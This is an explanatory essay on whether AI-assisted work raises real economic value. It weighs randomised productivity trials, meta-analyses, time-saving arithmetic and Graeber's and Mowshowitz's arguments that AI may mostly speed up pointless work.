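# Is the economic value of AI-assisted work real? Pointless jobs, saved time and the productivity evidence

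## What it means for AI-assisted work to have economic value

The economic value of AI-assisted work is the benefit people get when workers use artificial intelligence for part of their jobs, minus what it costs them. Economists and managers have argued over its size since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because the evidence is mixed. On single tasks, the gains are large. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports gains of 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments at real workplaces.

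Measured productivity gains are much smaller for firms and countries. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries. Around 70% of their firms use AI, yet over 80% report no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged the effect on US productivity small so far and traced the recent pickup mostly to causes older than generative AI. Other economists, including Imas, think the gains have begun to show. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually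 does, and much faster than in the economy overall. The gap may therefore be closing in the industries nearest the technology, but elsewhere it is still wide enough to need explaining.

### The terms

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing data and uses them to produce new text, images or audio. A chatbot is generative AI that people use through a chat window. The user types a request, reads the reply and puts whatever is useful into her own work. An agent, as Bengio and colleagues define it, pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or working on the web. A chatbot might draft the summary of a sales report, while an agent might fetch the sales figures, build the charts, write the summary and save the file.

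A task is one piece of work, such as drafting that report. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Task substitution happens when AI does all or part of a task that a worker used to do, and the job continues. Speeding up one task can leave the rest of the job unchanged. In an example from Imas, a software developer who writes code twice as fast still waits for colleagues to review it and still goes to the meetings.

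The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines labour productivity as real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. For large sectors, BLS measures output as value added, which is what an industry sells minus the goods and services it buys from others and uses up. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) treats value added as the value of the labour and capital that went into production. A company that sells $1 million of market studies and buys $300,000 of data and software subscriptions adds $700,000. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added over the whole economy.

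Total factor productivity compares output with labour and capital together, and its growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. If a firm buys its analysts faster computers and the analysts produce more, labour productivity goes up. Total factor productivity goes up only if output rises by more than the extra equipment accounts for.

Much of the evidence for large gains on tasks comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who uses the tool. Apart from the tool, the two groups then differ only by chance, so a gap between them that is too big for chance must come from the tool.

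### Value to whom

Value added is based on the prices buyers paid. Those prices are usually a fair guide to usefulness, but a poor one in several cases that are very common in office work. It helps to ask who gets the value.

For the worker, value means pay and everything else that makes a working week better or worse. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026), two economists at the Bank of Korea, write a worker's welfare as *U* = *u*(*C*, *L*, *M*), where *C* is the consumption her wage pays for, *L* is leisure, and *M* is the fulfilment she gets from her mix of tasks. They calculate *M* by weighting the time she spends on each task by how meaningful she finds it. So a tool can make her better off without changing her pay or output, by giving her rest or taking over drudgery. It can also make her worse off if it does the analysis she enjoyed and leaves her the formatting.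 In their survey of 5,512 Korean workers, those who saved more time with AI reported a bigger rise in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output.

An employer weighs what the work brings in against what it costs. According to *Value creation, bullshit jobs and the future of work* (Seth's Blog, 2026), a job is created whenever someone with the authority to hire decides that the work is worth more than the wage. But that is one person's judgement, and their reasons may not benefit the company. In *escape velocity from bullshit jobs*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an office worker whose manager hired him partly to fill out a budget. In what follows, value to the employer means value to the organisation that pays the wage.

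The value of work to society is what everyone gains from it minus what everyone gives up, which can be very different from its value to an employer. A reader's comment under Mowshowitz's post gives an example. The commenter recalls that the European Union offered small tax breaks to video games that promoted European values. Studios therefore paid clever people to write reports of 300 pages or more arguing that some shooting game did so, and governments paid other clever people to read them. The commenter guessed, without doing the calculation, that the writing and reading might cost about as much as the tax break was worth. A tool that writes such a report in half the time is clearly valuable to a studio. Society gains the writer's saved hours, as long as nobody responds by asking for reports twice as long.

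Contests for a fixed prize work the same way. Mowshowitz observes that Harvard will admit the same number of students however good the applications become. An applicant who improves her essay with AI gains a place only if someone else loses it, and if every applicant does the same, the gains cancel out.

### Where three saved hours go

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week at $50 an hour, or $2,000 a week. AI cuts the time she spends on a weekly report from five hours to two.

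That is a 60% time saving on the task, as good as the best results in the controlled studies. But the report was only an eighth of her week, so the saving on the job is three hours in 40, or 7.5%. Even a perfect tool that produced the report instantly would save her only 12.5%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, calls this ceiling Amdahl's law, after an old result in computing that the part of the work a tool cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. The average saving across a workforce is smaller still because some people do not use the tool. Suh and Oh found that workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week cut their working time by 3.8%, but only 37.4% of workers had done so, and over the whole workforce the cut was 1.4%. These two effects explain some of the gap between the task results and the national ones.

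The rest turns on what fills the three hours, for which her employer pays $150 a week.

| Where the three hours go | The analyst | Her employer | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other useful work | Same hours, same pay | Up to 7.5% more output for the same wage | A gain |
| Rest at the desk | Three hours of rest | Same output, same wage | A gain, all of it hers |
| More reports nobody needs | Same hours, same pay | One and a half extra reports, of no use | No gain |
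| A longer report with ten readers | Three hours free for other work | Ten colleagues lose 20 minutes each | A loss of 20 minutes |

If she puts the time into **other useful work**, she does in 40 hours what used to take 43, and output rises by 7.5%. That figure is probably a little high, since she or her manager had been leaving the extra work undone, presumably because it mattered less than the rest. The employer could instead employ fewer people, since thirteen such analysts can now do what fourteen did. Output per hour would still rise, but the gain to society would depend on what the fourteenth analyst does next.

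Suppose instead that she takes the saved time as **rest at the desk**. Her employer pays for 40 hours and gets the same output as before, and labour productivity does not change, because the hours she spends resting still count as hours worked. If she had gone home three hours early on the same weekly pay, the official figure would show output per hour up by 8.1%, for the same report and the same amount of rest. Economists call resting at work on-the-job leisure, and Suh and Oh think it explains much of what they saw in Korea. Across AI users, the correlation between the time a worker saved and the change in her output was 0.008, which is close to zero, while the share of work time spent on on-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. The workers estimated both their hours and their output themselves, and errors in such estimates push a correlation towards zero, so 0.008 may understate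 the real link. Still, there is no sign of a strong link in these data.

In the case of **more reports nobody needs**, the analyst is busier than anyone, but nobody is better off because nobody reads the extra reports. At two hours each, she can write one and a half more a week, and a manager who counts documents would see her output more than double. This can happen without bad management. Mowshowitz imagines a tax authority that demands 100 pages of paperwork per employee, which takes ten hours by hand and one hour with AI. In the long run, the authority might ask for 500 more complicated pages that take ten hours even with AI. He thought that would need at least a decade, so the saving would be real in the meantime. Official statistics would measure this case poorly. Unread reports inside a company add nothing to its sales, but if a rule obliges clients to buy them, sales go up and GDP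 counts them like any others.

**A longer report** can leave the company worse off even though the analyst's own records look excellent. The AI pads the text, she still finishes in two hours, and she spends the other three on something useful. But ten colleagues each need 20 extra minutes to read it, so they lose 200 minutes while she saves 180, and the company loses 20 minutes overall. With nine readers it would break even. If the ten are managers on $100 an hour, the company loses $333 of their time to save $150 of hers. This assumes that the extra pages contain nothing the readers can use. If the pages prevent one bad decision, the result would be different.

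Lijo has useful names for the two ways of counting time saved. On the stopwatch view, the count ends when the worker stops. On the ledger view, time saved is the difference between the whole workflow with the tool and the whole workflow without it, each followed until somebody uses the result. The title of his paper comes from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

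Errors also have to be counted, and Lijo does this by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task that get past the worker. The result is the most time that one error can take up, whoever's time it is, before the tool stops saving time overall. Suppose one in twenty of the analyst's AI-assisted reports goes out with a mistake that she would not have made by hand. She saves 180 minutes a report, and 180 divided by 0.05 is 3,600 minutes, or 60 hours. Correcting a wrong label on a chart takes far less time than that, but a wrong figure that ends up in a budget could easily waste more.

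### Three views of the gap

The value of a saved hour depends on how it is used, and the value of extra output depends on whether anyone needs it. The disagreement about AI and productivity is largely about which of the analyst's four outcomes is common.

One view is that the gains are real because AI speeds up tasks that somebody wants done, and that the benefit measured in experiments will spread as more people learn to use the tools. Another draws on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory that many people hold jobs even they cannot justify. On this view, AI mostly speeds up work that did not matter, and organisations fill the freed hours with more of it. A third view is that the gains are real but late or uncounted. Revenue may take time to follow, as Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) suspect after surveying 734 executives, or benefits such as an easier afternoon at work may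 never enter the statistics.

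## The case that the gains are real: experiments on tasks

The view that the gains are real rests mainly on randomised trials. These trials assign AI at random, so the keenest and ablest workers cannot choose it for themselves. In careful trials, the work is judged by experts who do not know which of it involved AI, or by customers who only want a problem solved, because workers rating their own output might flatter the tool. Researchers have run trials like this on writers, consultants and programmers, and in most of them the people with AI got more done per hour, often to a higher standard. That makes it hard to attribute the gains to differences between workers or to biased self-ratings.

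### The early trials

The four studies that made this case famous all tested AI from before 2025. Far more capable tools have since replaced it, so the results are a historical record of what people could do with the first generation of generative AI.

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release for marketers or a delicate email for managers. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. The others signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups spent the same time registering. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes and the ChatGPT group took 16,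 or 40% less. Grades rose by 18%.

Those figures probably understate how much ChatGPT helped the people who used it, because about a fifth of the ChatGPT group ignored it and 10–20% of the control group seem to have used it secretly. But the writers added little to its output. A third said they had handed in ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and most of the people who did edit stopped within two minutes. Editing did not raise their grades, and on average the graders marked the participants' ChatGPT-assisted work no higher than ChatGPT's raw output. So the trial measured how well GPT-3.5 wrote generic business prose as much as how productive people were with it. Noy and Zhang noted that their tasks needed no precise facts or knowledge of a particular firm, and they expected somewhat smaller gains in the real economy.

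*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on harder work with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The researchers designed the tasks with the firm's senior staff and randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One set of 18 tasks covered inventing and launching a new product. On these, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and human graders rated their work about 32% higher, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), Harvard Business School's summary of the published paper.

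The researchers also set a task chosen because it lay beyond GPT-4's abilities. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to solve a brand-strategy case that had a right answer. Without AI, 84.5% of them found it, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also had an introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers properly but missed a clue in the interviews, and the consultants tended to trust it.

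The researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result shows how people behave when the AI is wrong, but not how often that happens. A current model might well solve the case. The researchers could, however, mark answers right or wrong instead of asking a grader how good they looked. A grader may reward a memo's polish and miss its mistakes, which is a reason to be a little wary of the quality gains in both trials.

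Customer support work can be measured without graders, by whether the customer's problem is resolved. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. According to Imas's summary, agents with the assistant resolved 14–15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained 30–35%, while the most skilled gained very little and the quality of their work sometimes slipped. The company did not randomise who got the assistant first, so the estimate depends on the early and late groups being otherwise alike.

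Weaker customer service agents may gain more from AI partly because they follow its suggestions more often. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials tested the GitHub Copilot of 2022–23, a kind of autocomplete for code that was much simpler than the agents developers use now. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, finished changes that developers submit for colleagues to check. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more of them each week.

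The lottery decided only who could have Copilot, and many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who was not, and scaled up the difference to allow for the low uptake. The resulting estimate applies to developers who started using Copilot because of the offer, who may not be typical.

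The estimate is also noisy. With a standard error of 10.3 points, the data fit anything from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is clearly different from zero. A second Accenture trial, abandoned after layoffs hit 42% of the participants, had a negative estimate, and including it lowers the average to 21%. The evidence on quality was mixed too. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the changes, while at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues make a good case that Copilot helped these developers, but the exact number is unreliable, especially since the evaluation group METR found in a small 2025 trial that AI slowed experienced developers down.

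### Better answers instead of saved minutes

A more recent trial suggests that counting the hours saved can miss most of the benefit. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 in late 2025. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, read a report with a chart and a table, and wrote back with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, got an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model.

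Cruces and colleagues expressed the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise of one standard deviation takes an average performer past about 84% of the group. The AI assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with little or no education beyond high school, and by 0.83 among better-educated people. This cut the better-educated group's lead from 0.55 to 0.14, closing about three-quarters of the gap.

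But AI saved hardly any time. Less educated participants finished about one minute sooner than the control group, which took 11 minutes, and better educated participants finished about a minute and a half sooner. Asking participants how many minutes AI had saved them would have missed nearly all of the benefit. They earned gift cards for good answers and nothing for speed, which may explain some of the small time savings. An office with plenty of time and demanding readers might see the same pattern.

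The scores came from another AI model, GPT-5-mini, which might favour text that sounds like its own. To check, Cruces and colleagues had two economics students grade a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their marks were close to the model's. The participants may also have done little of the work themselves, since 64% of those who used the assistant pasted its text whole into their answers. The researchers therefore took the assistant away and asked everybody about the cause of the problem they had just written about. The people who had worked with AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better. However, among participants who had taken a lot of help, those who had spent little time on the task did much worse on these questions than those who had spent more.

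One of the more consistent findings in this research is that weaker workers gain most. In the BCG trial, the lower half of consultants improved by 31% and the upper half by 11%, and the support agents showed the same pattern. This makes the gains easier to believe, because it suggests that they come from the AI supplying the clear writing and familiar solutions that experienced people already have. But it also suggests that a firm full of experts should expect smaller gains than the headline figures.

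### How large is the average gain?

One trial can be a fluke, and researchers may pick tasks that suit AI. A meta-analysis reduces the risk of a fluke by pooling the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the precise ones, but it cannot fix a bad choice of tasks. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) pooled 45 studies of people using generative AI on work tasks, including all four of the early ones above. Their preferred estimate is that AI raises productivity on a task by about 17%. The results varied widely, but 83% of the individual estimates were positive.

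The 17% might be too high if researchers tend to publish striking results and leave dull ones unpublished. Small studies need large effects to look convincing, so this bias would make imprecise studies report bigger gains than precise ones. Coupé and Wu found that pattern. One standard correction, which assumes that the bias grows in proportion to a study's margin of error, cuts the average to 7.4%. Another, which assumes that it grows with the square of the margin, leaves the average at 16.7%. Coupé and Wu followed the usual practice of using the squared version when the simpler one still finds an effect. That is defensible, but the choice of formula more than doubles the estimate. A range of 7% to 17% seems a fairer summary of the early studies than 17% alone.

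They also estimated bigger gains in quantity (speed, or the number of items produced) than in quality, about 22% versus 8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Coupé and Wu found that experiments tended to show clearly larger effects than other designs on a measure of how closely AI use and output go together, but there was no reliable difference in percentage terms. In the developer trials, the method mattered even within the same companies. Cui and colleagues estimated a 26% gain in pull requests using random assignment, but 6% when they ignored it and compared how adopters and non-adopters had changed over time. The 26% figure should be more trustworthy, because developers who pick up a new tool on their own differ from those who do not, but the 6% estimate is much more precise.

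Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of software developers' productivity. They measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, the difference between the averages of the groups with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation. The overall *g* was 0.33. If productivity follows a bell curve, that means the average developer with AI is more productive than about 63% of those without it. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two are not statistically different from zero.

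The gains probably shrink somewhat outside the laboratory. Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, while real developers work inside old code, coordinate with others and wait for reviews. Maier and colleagues also found weaker effects in the studies with a lower risk of bias (0.08, against 0.50 in the others), although the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

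But part of the contrast comes from measuring gains in standard deviations. Before the trial at Microsoft, the average developer in the control group completed 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, because many weeks had none and a few had a lot. A gain of 27% is about 0.23 pull requests, or only 0.16 standard deviations. That is small on the *g* scale, though most managers would welcome 27% more output. The companies' 0.19 is therefore compatible with a worthwhile gain but, with only three company studies in the sample, also with no gain.

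Maier and colleagues added the studies one by one in order of date and saw no rise in the average between 2022 and 2025, though the models improved enormously. They took this as a hint that model ability may not be what limits programmers. That may be right for the autocomplete tools and chat assistants that dominate their sample, but the result is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which can take on a whole task rather than suggest the next line.

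### Did anybody want the work?

So far the evidence supports the claim that people work faster with AI, and often better, but it does not yet show whether the work was worth doing. Nobody needed the press releases in Noy and Zhang's trial, and the graders read them only because the researchers paid them to. The trial would have given the same result if all press releases were useless. BCG uses versions of the tasks in its experiment to screen job applicants, so they probably test skills the firm values, but they cannot show whether its clients benefit from its advice.

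To answer the charge that the work is pointless, a study has to count something that a person outside the process wanted. The study of support agents does this reasonably well, because customers brought the problems to the agents. Pull requests are harder to judge. An employer pays for the changes and a colleague checks them, but users may never use the feature.

The best evidence here comes from shoppers spending their own money. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report seven randomised experiments run at a large cross-border online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. In each, the company added generative AI to one part of its business for some customers or products and kept the old version for the rest, with prices unchanged.

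The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered questions from potential buyers. Sales were 16.3% higher among customers who got the chatbot than among those who got an automatic message that no help was available. That is a weak baseline, and some of the control group may have left in annoyance. Fang and colleagues also found that customers who had the chatbot, with a human to take over when needed, spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, although that estimate is less certain.

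The company had left a large share of these questions without a live answer because it had few human agents and thought problems after a sale were more urgent. Answering the rest became worthwhile at the price of a chatbot, though it presumably wasn't at a human wage. Work done by AI can therefore have value even if critics are right that nobody bothered to pay for some of it before.

The other gains were smaller. Using AI to interpret searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish raised sales by 2.9%, and adding AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%. Neither personalised marketing messages nor AI-written titles for Google adverts had a detectable effect on sales. The estimate for the titles was negative, perhaps because the model left out keywords that shoppers look for. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, so customers did not seem to regret the extra purchases. Fang and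 colleagues put the total at about $5 of extra sales per customer per year.

There are several reasons for caution. The $5 measures extra sales, not profit, and does not subtract the cost of building and running the AI. The company's managers picked the parts of the business where they expected AI to work. Fang and Yuan consulted for the company during the project, and another author worked there. A sale on this site may replace a sale on another, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains could shrink if every retailer adopts the same tools.

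In one of the seven experiments, AI agents wrote sellers' defences against chargebacks, which are customers' requests to have a card payment reversed. More than half of these disputes had gone unanswered, and the AI agents raised the sellers' success rate by 15%. If the customers' claims were false, this stopped fraud, but if they were honest, the sellers won money that the customers should have had back, and the AI added nothing overall.

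In a 2023 trial that Imas describes, 640 small-business owners in Kenya got either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had no effect on revenue or profit on average. Businesses that were already doing well gained about 15%, while struggling ones lost 8–10%.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Who wanted the output | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
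| Noy and Zhang | Time and grades on set writing tasks | Nobody outside the trial | 40% less time, 18% higher grades |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Speed, subtasks and grades on set consulting tasks | Nobody outside the trial | 25% faster, 12.2% more subtasks; worse on the hard case |
| Cruces and colleagues | Score on a set business problem | Nobody outside the trial | Much better answers, little time saved |
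| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests per week | The employer | 26% more |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Support issues resolved per hour | The customer who raised the issue | 14–15% more |
| Fang and colleagues | Sales to shoppers | The shopper who paid | From no detectable effect to 16.3% more |
| Kenyan business trial | Revenue and profit | The businesses' customers | No average effect |

Further down the table, the work is harder to call pointless and the gains are less uniform. The results from the online retailer and the support desk refute the strong claim that AI only speeds up work nobody wants, but they do not show how much office work is like a support desk and how much is like an unread report.

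Medicine offers an even plainer example of useful output, although the software reads X-rays rather than generating text. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women, which Imas also covers, doctors with AI support made 44% fewer readings of the scans and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under the standard method. Fewer cancers then appeared between screenings, so the extra ones found were probably not just harmless growths.

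### The argument from payment

Another argument for real gains needs no experiment. Companies spend their own money on AI, and the sums are growing very fast, so they must be getting something for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion it had a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Even after growth slowed, revenue rose by about 47% in a single quarter.

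The argument has some force, because a customer who pays by the month or by use can stop fairly easily, and buyers usually know their own business better than an outside economist does. Some of them also test before they buy. The three companies in the Copilot trials ran them to decide how widely to adopt the tool, and afterwards they gave it to everybody. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the control group were asking for access, though it owns GitHub, which makes Copilot, so its enthusiasm counts for less than Accenture's. The online retailer went from a handful of uses of generative AI in 2023 to more than 40 in 2024 and more than 60 in 2025. A company that expands its use after measuring a gain in sales is much better evidence than one that only signs a contract.

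The usual reply is that firms also pay for useless work. A video-game studio will buy AI to draft the reports it needs for a tax break, and rival firms will each buy AI to polish their bids for the same contract. These payments show that the buyer expects to gain, but not that anyone else benefits.

Firms may also buy AI because their executives expect the tools to pay off in two years, or fear that a competitor will benefit first. Imas reports that the finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues believed AI had raised productivity by much more than their own revenue figures implied. If the people who approve budgets overrate the gains, estimates based on spending will be too high as well.

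Hope of future returns should explain less of companies' AI spending as time passes, because a finance chief who has waited three years for a return will start asking questions. If AI revenue is still climbing steeply by then, it will be hard to attribute to hope. Some of that revenue could still come from useless work, since a company could keep renewing the software that writes its unread reports for as long as some rule requires them.

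## The case that AI mostly speeds up work that did not matter

Some critics suspect that a lot of office work is like the unread reports that a company files only because a rule requires them. If they are right, that would explain how AI can save people hours on their tasks without making the economy much more productive. The theory behind this suspicion comes mostly from David Graeber, who died in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, so others applied it to generative AI.

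### Graeber's theory

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would cut the working week in countries like Britain to 15 hours by the end of the century. Graeber (2013), in *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*, argued that Keynes had been right about the technology, but that new and pointless jobs took up the time it could have freed.

His statistics do little to support this. He found that between 1910 and 2000, professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers grew from a quarter of American workers to three-quarters, while farm, factory and domestic work collapsed. But the growing group includes nurses, teachers and cooks as well as telemarketers. A country that needed fewer farmhands and wanted more health care would show the same change.

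A school friend who had become a corporate lawyer in New York told Graeber that his job contributed nothing and should not exist. Graeber admitted that nobody can measure social value objectively, and he did not want to contradict people who believed in their work, so he asked about those who were themselves convinced that their work was useless. His 2018 book, *Bullshit Jobs*, defines a bullshit job as paid work so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it, although they feel obliged to pretend otherwise.

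Graeber also had a test that does not depend on the worker's opinion. He imagined everyone in an occupation vanishing overnight and considered what would happen. A city without nurses or refuse collectors would be in trouble at once. He was much less sure that anyone would suffer without lobbyists or telemarketers.

For the book, he gathered hundreds of accounts from people who thought their jobs were meaningless and sorted the jobs into five types. Generative AI would probably affect these types quite differently.

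| Type | What the job is for | Graeber's examples | Likely effect of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flunkies | Making a superior feel important | Door attendants, receptionists | Small, because the superior wants a person there |
| Goons | Pressing or deceiving others for an employer, or fending off rivals who do | Lobbyists, telemarketers, corporate lawyers | Both sides get a stronger weapon |
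| Duct tapers | Patching problems that somebody could fix for good | Programmers who repair shoddy code | Patches get cheaper, but so do proper repairs |
| Box tickers | Making it look as if something useful is happening | Compliance officers, writers of in-house magazines | AI writes most of the documents |
| Taskmasters | Creating extra work for people who do not need it | Middle managers | Asking for more work gets easier |

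The theory fits chatbots best when the work is box ticking. This work usually produces a document, and if the document only has to exist, a chatbot's draft is good enough. A chatbot is much less useful to an office assistant whose boss wants someone to greet visitors.

Graeber thought that more than half of all work was pointless, counting the useless parts of useful jobs. Workers report far less pointless work than that. In a British poll, 37% doubted that their job contributed anything meaningful, and in a European survey, fewer than 8% called their work useless.

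He also had to explain why a company would pay for any of this. His essay called it a mystery, since a business that wants profits should not hire people it does not need. The Soviet state had promised everyone a job, so its department stores used three clerks to sell a piece of meat. For capitalist countries, his explanation was political and moral. He argued that powerful people fear a population with time on its hands, and that the public tends to feel that anyone who won't submit to long hours deserves nothing. He thought the system had grown out of about a century of trial and error, without anybody designing it.

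The book also offers an explanation from inside the firm, which Graeber called managerial feudalism. Managers gain status from the number of people under them, as lords did from their retainers, so they hire more than they need. This is easier to believe than the political explanation because it requires only that managers act in their own interest. If a manager's status depends on having a team of twelve, he has little reason to reveal that AI lets eight of them do the work, and is more likely to find something else for the other four to do.

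### Older versions of the same worry

Decades before Graeber, the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson coined Parkinson's law, the maxim that work expands to fill the time available for it. In *Productivity and Bullshit*, Poleg connects the law to an example that the media theorist Marshall McLuhan gave in 1964. The telephone let people settle things by talking, but it increased typing because callers kept asking each other to send a memo about what they had just discussed. Businesses hired many more typists, and McLuhan wrote of "pyramids of paperwork" rising on the telephone network of a single company.

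AI could plausibly do the same. If a summary of every meeting takes no effort to write, people may start to expect one, and then somebody has to check it.

Yet the economy became more productive while the memos piled up, and Poleg gives two possible reasons. One is that telephones saved more time than the extra paperwork wasted, and also let companies make better use of land by moving into high-rise buildings, away from their suppliers and customers. The other is that the paperwork was itself part of the growth. McLuhan accused Parkinson of missing that moving information had become the main work, and that it looked like waste only to people used to factories.

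Poleg goes further and suggests that all work is valuable, because a great deal of aimless activity occasionally turns up something good. He compares it to drug companies testing combinations of chemicals. That seems too generous. A chemist who throws away 1,000 failed compounds has learned that they do not work, while a company that files 1,000 unread memos has usually learned nothing. Still, as with the telephone, pointless work can grow at the same time as productivity, so finding more of it in an office does not prove that the new tool has failed.

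### The make-work dilemma

Mowshowitz describes a more extreme version of Parkinson's law, which he credits to two people he calls Samo and Ben. In this version, make-work (tasks that exist to fill time, budgets or formal requirements) dominates the economy. Whether AI automates make-work or useful work, organisations create new make-work for the people it frees, so nobody ends up better off.

He gives two examples. Students use ChatGPT to skip their homework, so New York City's schools ban it and the students go back to doing their homework. An office worker's job is to support his managers' rivalries and make clients feel appreciated. He writes his emails faster with ChatGPT, so his employer gives him more in-person meetings, calls and forms.

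Homework is a weak example. Nobody needs a fourteen-year-old's essay on *Macbeth*, but she is supposed to learn something by writing it. When the benefit comes from doing the task, automating it destroys the value, and a school that bans the tool may be protecting something useful. The office worker's case is closer to what Samo and Ben have in mind.

Taken literally, their dilemma means that no invention can ever raise real productivity. Mowshowitz compares this to the Malthusian trap, the old idea that whenever the food supply increases, population grows until living standards fall back to where they started. This described much of history fairly well until the Industrial Revolution, when output began to grow faster than population could. He asks whether AI could similarly raise output faster than make-work can absorb it.

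His answer depends on how quickly pointless work grows, for which he gives two possible laws. Under what he calls Samo's Law of Bullshit, it rapidly expands to fill any slack, meaning spare time or money. Under the Law of Marginal Bullshit, there is steady pressure towards slightly more of it, and organisations with more slack resist less, so a rich company tolerates another committee that a nearly broke one would reject. Under either law, pointless work eventually ruins an organisation that stops finding new slack.

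The two laws lead to different predictions about the analyst who saves three hours a week on her report. If Samo's Law is right, her manager will fill those hours within weeks and nobody will ever see a gain. If pointless work instead grows by, say, a quarter of an hour a week each year, she will keep some of the saved time for twelve years. By then, better tools may have saved her another three hours.

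Mowshowitz argues for the slower law on the grounds that people notice economic growth and enjoy it, which they would not do if new make-work immediately cancelled every improvement. This argument is fairly crude, but it does count against the extreme version. The fall in working hours does too. The average British worker worked about 56 hours a week in 1900 and 31 in 2018. Part of the fall comes from the rise of part-time work, and 31 is still double what Keynes predicted, but people clearly took some of the benefit of a century of technology as free time.

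### Outrunning the paperwork

Mowshowitz imagined tax paperwork that AI cuts from ten hours to one. To use up the whole saving, the tax authority would have to make its demands roughly ten times as heavy, for instance by going from 100 pages to 500 that each take twice as long to complete. He expected this change to take at least a decade.

Suppose the paperwork is annual and the time it takes climbs evenly from one hour back to ten over those ten years. Even if the AI never improves, the employer would spend 45 fewer hours on each employee over the decade than if the old ten-hour forms had stayed. A tenfold increase in paperwork over ten years is about 26% a year, so if the human time needed for a given amount of paperwork keeps falling by about 21% a year, the burden never rises. If that time falls faster, the burden keeps shrinking. This is the "escape velocity" in Mowshowitz's title.

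Whether AI can keep saving time depends on which part of the work is left. Once software fills in every page, people spend the remaining time checking and signing, and a better model won't necessarily make a cautious finance director sign faster. But if software can do the whole job, the authority's demand for 500 pages instead of 100 may take people almost no extra time.

Some of Mowshowitz's readers objected that officials can use AI too. He had assumed that people would have to come up with the extra pages themselves. A regulator with a chatbot could draft 400 new pages in an afternoon, but it would still have to consult on them and get them approved, which often takes longer than drafting.

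He also considered what organisations could do if adding pages was too slow. They could ban or restrict AI, but he thought this would mostly fail because people can get it so easily. Rules letting only licensed professionals use AI for some kinds of work might delay things for a while.

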